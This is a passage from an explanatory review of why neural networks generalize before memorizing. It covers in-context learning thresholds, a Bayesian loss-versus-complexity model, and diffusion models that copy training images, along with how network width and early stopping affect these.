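Four times the width gives roughly 16 times the parameters, so the threshold rose about in proportion to the parameter count, as expected from a simple storage limit. But this is the lower threshold, which Gibson and colleagues later moved without changing the network's capacity. Park and colleagues also attribute the rise to speed, arguing that the memorizing circuits develop relatively sooner in larger networks. If the K^0.7 law applied here, a 16-fold rise would require memorizing to speed up about seven times more than generalizing.

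Every network received the same amount of computation, so wider networks trained for fewer steps. The shorter training probably doesn't explain why the widest network failed to generalize with fewer chains. That network had enough steps to learn counting at K = 1,024, and Gibson and colleagues found that the time needed to learn counting hardly depends on K above the threshold.

When Park and colleagues instead trained every network for 10,000 steps, the larger networks generalized more readily, as Kirsch and colleagues had found in 2022 on a different task. Park and colleagues argue that the smaller networks only needed more steps. Given the same computation, the smaller networks generalized with fewer chains. Both findings can be correct, because the first reflects how many steps a network needs and the second how many chains it needs.

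In an earlier study, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) also found a higher threshold in larger networks, but only up to a certain size. They trained transformers to predict a weighted sum of eight numbers plus noise. Each task had its own hidden weights, which the network could work out from up to 16 examples. They defined the threshold as the number of tasks above which more training data moved the network towards the general method rather than the stored tasks.

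The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a transformer with four layers and a width of 64, and between 16,384 and 32,768 for one with eight layers and a width of 128. The larger network has roughly eight times as many parameters, so the threshold again rose about in proportion. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the larger network was already so big that capacity no longer mattered.

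Raventós and colleagues define their threshold by what happens with more training, so it is closer to the upper threshold than the lower one. Training the small network four times as long did not move the threshold, which fits a storage limit better than slow memorizing. But if memorization time grows as it did for Gibson and colleagues, four times the training only halves the remaining distance to the true threshold. Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of tasks between tests, so they could easily have missed such a shift.

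Two other results are harder to explain by storage alone. First, the transformer did better on new tasks than a predictor that remembers every task imprecisely, even with the amount of blur chosen to work best on new tasks. The transformer was therefore not just storing blurry versions of the old tasks. Second, the threshold roughly doubled each time the number of hidden weights per task doubled. Larger tasks take more room, so a fixed storage limit should have allowed fewer of them. However, the extra hidden weights could also have made the general method slower to learn or memorizing more useful, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

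A more direct test would widen the network while adjusting the gradients of the two circuits to keep their relative speeds fixed. If speed alone sets the lower threshold, that threshold should then stop rising with width. The upper threshold should still rise if it reflects how much the network can store, provided every network trains long enough to memorize as much as it can.

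## Why can a larger network lose a generalizing solution that a smaller one keeps?

A network that generalizes first can replace its general method with stored answers as training continues, and some larger networks do this sooner. So a smaller network trained for the same number of steps may still be generalizing when training stops. The effect of size also depends on which part of the network grows. Wider feed-forward layers led to more memorizing in one study, while a larger embedding width made generalization last longer in another.

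### Early results on width and depth

In 2023, Singh and colleagues varied both width and depth in the study of handwritten characters that made transience widely known. Their standard transformer had 12 layers and an embedding width of 64, meaning that a list of 64 numbers represented each item as it passed through the network. They ran each setting with two random seeds for up to 50 million steps.

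Depth made no consistent difference. Accuracy at copying labels from the input peaked lower with 18 layers than with 12, and declined at about the same rate at every depth. A larger embedding width raised the peak and slowed the decline, so extra width helped these networks keep the generalizing solution.

Every layer reads from and writes to the same list of numbers, so copying and storing may compete for space in it. A wider network might also just be better at copying. To check, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on data that only copying could solve and others on data that only stored labels could solve. Larger widths improved storage but didn't consistently improve copying, so they attribute the slower decline to weaker competition between the two. The evidence is indirect because they inferred the competition from accuracy rather than measuring it inside the network.

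Other experiments suggest that the stored labels sit mainly in the feed-forward layers. Copying lasted longer when Singh and colleagues applied weight decay only to those layers, but still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports a related result for a three-block transformer trained on regression tasks. Removing the parts of one block's feed-forward weights that least affected the output made the network worse on memorized tasks and better on new ones, where it recovered about half the performance it had lost since its peak earlier in training.

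Widening the feed-forward layers may therefore help mostly with memorizing, while widening the embedding adds capacity for both memorizing and generalizing. No experiment has varied the two widths separately on the same task.

### Weighing loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models training as a gradual choice between a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, using Bayes' rule to update the odds between the two as evidence comes in.

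In Wurgaft and colleagues' simplest task, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of K urns, and the network has to predict the next ball. As in the Markov chain task, the generalizing predictor counts what has appeared so far, while the memorizing one identifies the likely urns and uses their stored proportions. The team also tested in-context regression and a labeling task based on the one Nguyen and Reddy used.

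Simpler predictors start with a higher probability. A predictor that takes C bits to describe has a starting probability proportional to 2^(−C^β), where β sets how heavily complexity counts. The memorizing predictor's description includes a table of every urn, so it gets longer as the number of urns, K, grows, while the generalizing predictor's does not.

Training then favours whichever predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, which is almost always the memorizing one. For an ideal Bayesian learner, each example would shift the log odds by the difference in loss, ΔL. Real networks learn less from each step as training continues. Their loss typically approaches its final value as A/n^α at step n, and adding this up over N steps gives a total roughly proportional to N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues use that total as the effective amount of evidence, so the log odds in favour of memorizing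 are

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| η | natural logarithm of the odds of memorizing against generalizing |
| N | number of training steps |
| ΔL | the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks, minus the memorizing predictor's |
| C_M, C_G | bits needed to describe the memorizing and generalizing predictors |
| α | how quickly the evidence gained per step declines |
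| β | how heavily complexity counts |
| γ | overall strength of the loss term |

The formula turns η into a mixture of the two predictors. The memorizing predictor gets a weight of σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), which is 12% at η = −2, 50% at η = 0 and 88% at η = 2. Memorizing takes over when η = 0. Solving for N gives the takeover time:

N* = [ln 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks delays the takeover in two ways. It lengthens the table, which raises C_M. It also reduces ΔL, because a predictor that has memorized many urns has a close match for almost any new one, so it behaves more like the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that N* would grow faster than linearly with K, and they observed this in the urn task.

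If the two predictors become nearly identical, ΔL approaches zero and memorization may never take over in practice. Losing the general method would then do little harm anyway. The harm is greatest when there are enough tasks for the network to generalize first, but too few for the stored tasks to cover new ones well.

### How feed-forward width changes the takeover

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers with an embedding width of 64 and feed-forward widths of 32, 256 and 512. For some numbers of tasks, the wider networks still memorized while the narrower ones generalized. When Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula to each width, β fell exponentially as width increased.

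A smaller β reduces the penalty on the longer description, so the takeover happens earlier. In a made-up example, C_M is 100,000 bits, C_G is 10,000 bits, α is 0.5 and γ × ΔL is 0.5.

| β | Complexity penalty | Takeover step N* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | about 90,000 |
| 0.4 | 42 | about 7,000 |
| 0.3 | 11 | about 480 |

In the first row, the penalty is 0.693 × (316 − 100) ≈ 150, and N* is (150 / 0.5)² = 90,000. Lowering β to 0.4 makes the penalty 3.6 times smaller. With α = 0.5, the takeover time is proportional to the square of the penalty, so the takeover comes about 13 times earlier. If a narrow network has β = 0.5 and a wide one has β = 0.4, then after 50,000 training steps the narrow network is generalizing and the wide one is memorizing.

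The same numbers show why the wider network memorizes more tasks. After 100,000 steps, the network with β = 0.5 favours memorizing if the description takes fewer than about 108,000 bits. With β = 0.4, the limit is about 1.2 million bits. The difference would be smaller in practice, because ΔL shrinks as tasks are added.

### Does the formula explain the effect of width?

The formula describes the networks' behaviour well. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity, and tested the formula on the rest. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions, each with 11 training runs. On average, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions, and its rank correlation with the urn networks' predictions was 0.97. Without α, the formula predicted much too fast a shift to memorizing, and without β, it penalized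 complexity much too strongly.

But the fit doesn't explain why width has this effect. The description lengths C_M and C_G depend only on the predictors, so only the fitted constants can reflect a change in width. Saying that wider networks have a lower β only restates the finding that they memorize more. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how training produces the trade-off inside a transformer. Three widths are also too few to establish an exponential law, since many other curves would fit three points.

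The derivation also has a weak step. It defines γ as a constant divided by the predictor's own loss, but then uses the same γ for both predictors. If each predictor had its own γ, the losses would cancel and the formula would contain no ΔL. The fit to the data therefore supports the formula better than the derivation does.

Complexity is also hard to measure. The length of the shortest program for a predictor can't be computed in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed Python code for each predictor, together with any table it needed, and used the smallest file size. This estimate failed in three versions of the labeling task with few items to store, where the networks strongly preferred memorizing even though the memorizing and generalizing programs compressed to about the same size. The formula fitted these cases well only after the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing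 program by five.

The learning rate also affects the takeover. At a constant rate, the networks often stopped partway between the two predictors, although by the formula they should have memorized fully. Gradually lowering the rate brought some networks closer to the formula, but in the regression task this effect largely disappeared when the learning rate took 5,000 steps to reach its peak instead of 500. In the urn task, the two slowest takeovers came later than predicted even with a falling rate.

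### Where learning speeds predict something different

Nguyen and Reddy's speed-based theory also predicts that a network that memorizes faster will memorize on more tasks, but it explains the later loss of generalization differently. Once a network can generalize by copying labels, little error is left to correct, so memorizing continues only slowly. Regularization then removes the copying circuit, which is no longer needed. In their one-layer transformer, copying faded when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the feed-forward weights.

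In the Bayesian account, memorizing replaces generalizing because it has a lower loss, so no regularization penalty is necessary. Singh and colleagues also saw copying fade without any regularization.

A difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the item to be labeled exactly matches one in the input, so copying can be as accurate as memory and ΔL can be close to zero. The formula then predicts an extremely late takeover unless something else weakens copying. Wurgaft and colleagues added noise to every item. Copying then compares two noisy items, while memorizing compares one noisy item with a clean stored one, so memorizing has the lower loss. Training the same network with and without the noise, using no weight decay in either case, would test this explanation.

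The accounts also make different predictions about networks that differ only in their random seed. The speed-based theory predicts the split between copying and storing that Nguyen and Reddy saw near their threshold. The formula does not, because it gives the same mixture for every network with the same training time and number of tasks.

A third difference is whether a smaller network keeps its general method permanently. According to the formula, memorizing eventually takes over whenever it has the lower loss, so the smaller network would only lose its general method later. If storage is the limit, as Gibson and colleagues suggest for their upper threshold, a network with too little room for the tasks would keep generalizing however long it trained, though a larger one might not.

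Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported, a number of tasks above which more training favours the general method. With 256 or 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both the general and the memorizing method over 100,000 steps, but approached the memorizing one faster. They expect the networks to end up closer to the memorizing method eventually, but this did not happen in these runs. The networks were still getting closer to the general method when training ended, so the result doesn't rule out a permanent threshold.

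Raising the learning rate of the feed-forward layers without widening them could separate the effect of speed from that of complexity. The speed-based theory predicts that this would increase memorization, as extra width does. The Bayesian formula has no separate term for the speed of each part of the network, so it can't predict the result without refitting its constants.

### Generalizing first without competing circuits

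A network can generalize and then memorize even without separate, competing circuits. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) showed this with models whose features stay fixed, the extreme case of lazy training.

The study used the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, in which the model must work out each task's hidden weights from examples. Each xᵢ is the list of numbers in one example, yᵢ is its answer, and x is the new list whose answer the model must predict.

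Turnbull and Simon showed that a fixed-feature model learns this task in order of mathematical degree, which is the number of inputs multiplied together. It first learns a term of degree one, which applies the average weights of the training tasks to x. Next it learns a term of degree three, proportional to

Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ · x).

This term works for new tasks because the products of yᵢ and xᵢ reveal the hidden weights. In one dimension, suppose the hidden weight is 2 and the example inputs are 1 and −1. The answers are 2 and −2, so both products equal the hidden weight. Higher-degree terms then pull the estimate towards the nearest training task.

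The generalizing solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorizing one. In a model with 8,192 features and eight training tasks, the error on new tasks was lowest after about a million examples, when the model had fully learned the degree-three term. That error began to rise after about ten million examples, as the model learned higher-degree terms.

Those terms depend on irregularities in the set of training tasks, such as kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. A small random set usually has more irregularities than a large one, but a small set can also be regular. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks with three hidden weights each so that the tasks averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. A model with 65,536 features generalized almost perfectly from these four tasks and had not memorized them after more than 800 million examples.

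The same irregularities affected transformers, whose features do change. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 tasks. Networks trained on an ordinary random set memorized first. Reducing the kurtosis delayed memorization, and removing it kept the networks generalizing for all 300,000 steps.

Description length alone makes this result hard to explain. In both modified sets, half the tasks were the negatives of the other half, so an efficient table would need only about half as many entries as for the random set. If ΔL were the same for all three sets, the Bayesian formula would predict earlier memorization on the modified sets, but memorization came later. The two modified sets also need tables of about the same length, yet the networks behaved differently on them. Differences in ΔL might account for this, but nobody has fitted the formula to these runs.

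The fixed-feature theory's models correspond to infinitely wide two-layer networks whose first layer never changes, and they still generalize before they memorize. In such networks, the effect of width on the takeover should level off once there are enough features. The fitted trend in β suggests otherwise, because if β kept falling towards zero, C_M^β and C_G^β would both approach 1, the penalty would vanish and memorizing would take over almost immediately. Wurgaft and colleagues tested widths only up to 512, in networks whose features change, so both patterns could hold in their own settings.

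The theory suggests how a small network could keep the general method. A model with too few features can't fit all the higher-degree terms, so it might stay close to the degree-three solution for much longer, or permanently. This is an inference, because Turnbull and Simon did not vary the number of features while keeping the task fixed. Doing so, and training well past the point where the largest model memorizes, would show whether smaller models memorize more slowly or can't memorize at all.

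## Does the same race occur in networks that generate images?

Networks that generate images also generalize before they memorize. They first learn to produce convincing new images, and if training continues long enough, they start to reproduce their training images. Larger networks start memorizing in fewer steps. In one study, extra width sped up both processes equally, while in another it sped up only memorization.

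### Why a perfect fit would copy the training images

Many image generators are diffusion models, which create images by removing noise. In training, the network receives images with random noise added and learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise that the network predicts.

Many different originals could have produced the same noisy image, so the network's best guess is an average of them, weighted by how likely each one is. If the training images xᵢ are the only possible originals, the best guess for a noisy image y is

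Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²),

where σ is the strength of the noise and the weights add up to 1. Suppose there are two training images of one pixel each, with brightness 0 and 1, and the noisy image has brightness 0.4. With σ = 1, the best guess is about 0.475. With σ = 0.1, it is less than 0.0001. As the noise is reduced, the guess settles on the nearest training image, so a network that fits the training loss perfectly ends up reproducing that image.

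In modular arithmetic, a network that has learned the rule also answers every training question correctly. Diffusion models are different, because copying the training images gives the lowest possible training loss. Marion and Wu (2026) therefore argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model can't fully memorize its training set and still generate new images. Long training favours memorizing, as it did in the in-context learning tasks where memorizing had the lower loss.

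### Face generators of three sizes

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when generalization and memorization each begin. They trained U-Nets, a common type of image network, on 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. The networks had a base width W of 16, 32 or 64 channels, which gave them about 1, 4 or 16 million parameters.

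At intervals during training, the researchers generated 10,000 images from each network. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real images outside the training set; lower is better. To detect copying, they divided each generated image's distance from the nearest training image by its distance from the second nearest, and counted a ratio below one third as a copy. For example, an image at distances of 2 and 10 has a ratio of 0.2, so it would count as a copy.

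Here T_gen is the step at which the FID reaches its low plateau, and T_mem is the step at which the network starts copying training images. At W = 32, T_gen was about 100,000 steps for any number of training images n, while T_mem was about 300n. A network trained on 1,000 faces would start copying at about step 300,000, and one trained on 10,000 faces at about step 3,000,000. The two times are equal at about 330 images. With fewer images, copying starts before the network produces its best samples.

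T_gen was proportional to 1/W and T_mem to n/W, so doubling the width halved both. Scaling the results for W = 32 gives these values for 1,000 training images:

| Width | Good samples from step | Copies from step | Steps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| 32 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 64 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |

For every width, the time when a network starts producing good samples and the time when it starts copying training images still meet at about 330 images. But the safe window between them lasts fewer training steps in wider networks. After 200,000 steps, the narrowest network has only just started to produce good samples, while the widest is already copying. If doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic per step, however, it also doubles the window measured in total computation.

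The evidence for an equal speed-up comes from only three widths, and Bonnaire and colleagues say that mapping the effect of size would require testing a much wider range. They also divided each copying curve by its final value before comparing widths, which makes the timing easier to compare but hides any difference in how much each network eventually copies.

Both times may fall with width simply because wider networks take larger effective steps at a fixed learning rate. Doubling the width would then act like doubling the learning rate and halve both times.

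Repetition of the training images doesn't explain why T_mem grows with n. When Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that each image appeared once per step, T_mem was still proportional to n. Images in a larger set therefore had to appear more times before the network copied them. The runs with batches of 512 can't rule out that copying begins after a fixed number of repetitions, because 300n steps show each image about 150,000 times regardless of n.

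### Shared structure first, individual images later

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a random-features model, a two-layer network with p hidden units and a fixed first layer. Training changes only the output weights, so the error separates into independent parts. Each part shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the training time and λ sets the speed. After 5 units of time, a part with λ = 1 is more than 99% learned, while one with λ = 0.01 is only 5% learned and takes 300 units to reach 95%.

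These parts form two groups. The fast group captures the smooth structure that all the data share, and its speed doesn't depend on n. The slow group fits the sharp changes close to individual training examples, and it gets slower as n grows.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same pattern in a broader class of models with fixed features. To copy an image, the network's prediction has to point towards it from every nearby noisy image. That small region makes up only 1/n of the training data, so the network learns it n times more slowly. Their lower limit for the memorization time is proportional to

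n / σ^ν,

where ν depends on the type of model. It is 1 for very wide ReLU networks with fixed features and 2 for random-features models, so halving the noise σ doubles the limit in one case and quadruples it in the other. The formula has no term for width, so it explains the effect of dataset size but not the effect of network size.

The random-features model does include width, through p, and it suggests when extra width might favour copying. T_gen does not depend on p. At low noise, the formula for the memorization time is approximately proportional to

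n × r / (√r − 1)², where r = p/n.

For a fixed n, the second factor is 4 at r = 4, about 1.8 at r = 16 and about 1.2 at r = 100. Going from 4 hidden units per training example to 16 therefore makes memorizing more than twice as fast, but going far beyond 100 makes little difference. By this formula, added width favours copying mainly in networks with few hidden units per training example. The formula describes the details the network learns most slowly, so it is a better guide to when the network finishes memorizing than to when the first copies appear.

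The model also has a storage limit, n*(p). With more training examples than n*, the network can't represent the sharp details around each one, so it never copies, however long it trains. In the random-features model, n* equals p. For the U-Nets, Bonnaire and colleagues looked for the smallest training set that produced no copies after training for T_gen, 3T_gen and 8T_gen. That size rises with training time, and they expect it to level off at n*. If T_mem is 300n, the three sizes should be about 330, 1,000 and 2,700 images at W = 32.

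The meeting point thus depends on speed and n* on storage, much like the two thresholds Gibson and colleagues found for in-context learning. If a larger network raises n* but leaves the meeting point at 330 images, it will eventually copy training sets that a smaller network could never copy.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, showed that the slow group causes copying in an ordinary U-Net, whose features change during training. They trained it on 256 faces and found the same two groups, with a gap between them that lasted throughout training. They then added a penalty on the squared weights, just strong enough to suppress the slow group. With the penalty, the network made no copies over 10,000 steps, whereas about half its images were copies without it. The penalty did not increase the loss on held-out images.

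### Does size favour copying?

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that wider networks copied their training data much sooner. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 strings of 16 symbols from an artificial grammar, so they could check whether each new string followed the rules. At width 4,096, more than 95% of the generated strings were copies within 4,000 epochs. At width 256, barely 10% were copies after 100,000 epochs. The wider networks also took slightly longer to produce valid strings, which further shortened the period between learning the rules and copying.

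The narrowest network may have copied so little because it lacked capacity. The grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings, so storing one takes up to 33 bits, and storing all 20,000 takes about 650,000 bits. Judging by the sizes of the wider networks, the network of width 256 has roughly 1.6 million parameters. At the 0.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter measured in other networks, the strings would fill between 11% and 80% of its capacity. If the true share is near 80%, widening the network would speed up memorizing enormously, as it did for Song and Ye.

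The delay in producing valid strings could have a separate cause, because Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 at every width, which may have been too high for the widest network. They also tested networks on pictures of faces, and one with 109 million parameters started copying earlier than one with 63 million.

In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) found that larger networks took fewer training steps both to learn the rule governing their training images and to copy those images. The networks were diffusion transformers with 2.2 million to 130 million parameters. Each training image had 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of G pixels, and each group had to contain an even number of black ones. The researchers defined T_gen as the step at which 90% of generated images obeyed this rule, and T_mem as the step at which about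 10% were copies of training images.

The difficulty of the rule affected T_gen far more than T_mem. In the 16.5-million-parameter network, T_gen was about 1,000 steps for groups of two pixels, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. T_mem was about 35 × n^1.14 for every rule, or about 460,000 steps for 4,096 images. Copying therefore took 46 times as many steps to begin as rule learning for groups of three, but less than five times as many for groups of four.

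With groups of six, this network learned the rule from 4,096 images but not from 1,024 or 2,048, because copying started first. Even the largest network couldn't learn the rule for groups of nine or more. Making a network larger doesn't necessarily help it learn a difficult rule, because copying also starts sooner.

Some of this rule learning may rely on memorized pieces. Only four groups of three pixels are valid, so a network could store all four and combine them into new images. Wang and colleagues found that most of the new images recombined groups from the training set.

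GPT models, which predicted pixels one at a time as a language model predicts words, also learned the rule before they began copying. They did both much sooner than diffusion models of similar size, with a shorter window between the two. Wang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models learn more slowly because the added noise makes each training image look different every time.

| Model | Parameters | Formula for T_mem | T_mem for 4,096 images |
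|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 16.5 million | 35 × n^1.14 | about 460,000 steps |
| GPT | 22 million | 2.1 × n^0.97 | about 6,700 steps |
| Larger GPT | 86 million | 0.5 × n^1.06 | about 3,400 steps |

The larger GPT is twice as wide as the smaller one and started copying in about half as many steps, which matches the 1/W rule for the face generators. But it also has twice as many layers, so width may not be the only cause.

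Marion and Wu compared U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The larger networks again started copying sooner, but their best samples before that point were better. Marion and Wu did not measure how long each network took to reach a fixed quality, so their results don't show whether greater size sped up generalization more than copying.

| Study | Effect of size on T_gen | Effect of size on T_mem |
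|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues | proportional to 1/W | proportional to 1/W |
| Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues | slightly longer | much shorter |
| Wang and colleagues | shorter | shorter |
| Marion and Wu | not measured | shorter |

All four studies found that larger networks copy sooner, but they don't establish that size generally favours copying over generalizing. Most plausibly, extra width favours copying when a network has barely enough capacity to store its training set, and speeds up both processes about equally when it has plenty. This is hard to check for the face generators because approximate copies count, and nobody knows how many bits are needed to store one. A better test would use many widths on the same data, tune the learning rate for each, and record the copying and generalization times along with the final share of copies.

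### Stopping before the copies appear

Good samples appear before copies do, so one way to prevent copying is to stop training early. Favero and colleagues trained a network of about 500 million parameters on 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs and stopped when the training and held-out losses began to diverge. The network reached an FID of 5.4, and none of its images were copies. With longer training, about 1% were copies, and networks trained on much smaller sets eventually produced only copies. A network with ample capacity to memorize can thus still generate new images if training stops in time.

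In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and started both from the same noise. The networks generated nearly identical faces until copying began, so they must have first learned structure that the two sets shared. After that, each network's faces became more like those in its own training set. A diffusion model for text, with 165 million parameters, also started copying after a time proportional to the size of its training set.

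Early stopping can also keep extra size from doing harm. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, with early stopping, the test error of simplified networks didn't grow as they gained more features. But the right stopping point changes with size. With 1,000 faces, stopping at step 200,000 avoids copying at W = 32, but a network with W = 64 would start copying at step 150,000. The wider network would need to stop sooner or train on more images. With 2,000 faces, it would not start copying until step 300,000.

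Changing the batch size may also move the stopping point, but the evidence conflicts. Favero and colleagues found that copying started after about the same number of steps with small batches as with the whole training set. In Marion and Wu's networks, doubling the batch size halved that number. Watching the loss on held-out images is therefore safer than relying on a fixed step count. In the face generators, this loss started to rise before the first copies appeared.

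The FID is less useful as a warning of copying, because copies of real photographs can score well. Marion and Wu found almost no difference between FIDs measured against training images and those measured against test images, even while their network was copying.

A network that doesn't copy its training data can still generate poor samples. In the theory of *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), a network can fit its training data long before it starts copying, and in between it generates neither realistic new data nor training examples. Some training sets are also too small for early stopping to help. Favero and colleagues used a grammar that takes about 4,096 training strings to learn. With far fewer, their networks produced valid strings only by copying.

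A network can also start to copy parts of its training data before it copies whole examples. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured this as

(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share),

where each share is the fraction of generated substrings that also occur in the training set. If chance alone would give 20% and the network produces 36%, the score is 0.2. This score rose before complete copies appeared, and the networks began to overuse the most common patterns. In both the grammar and the face experiments, smaller networks started copying later but spent longer in this stage.
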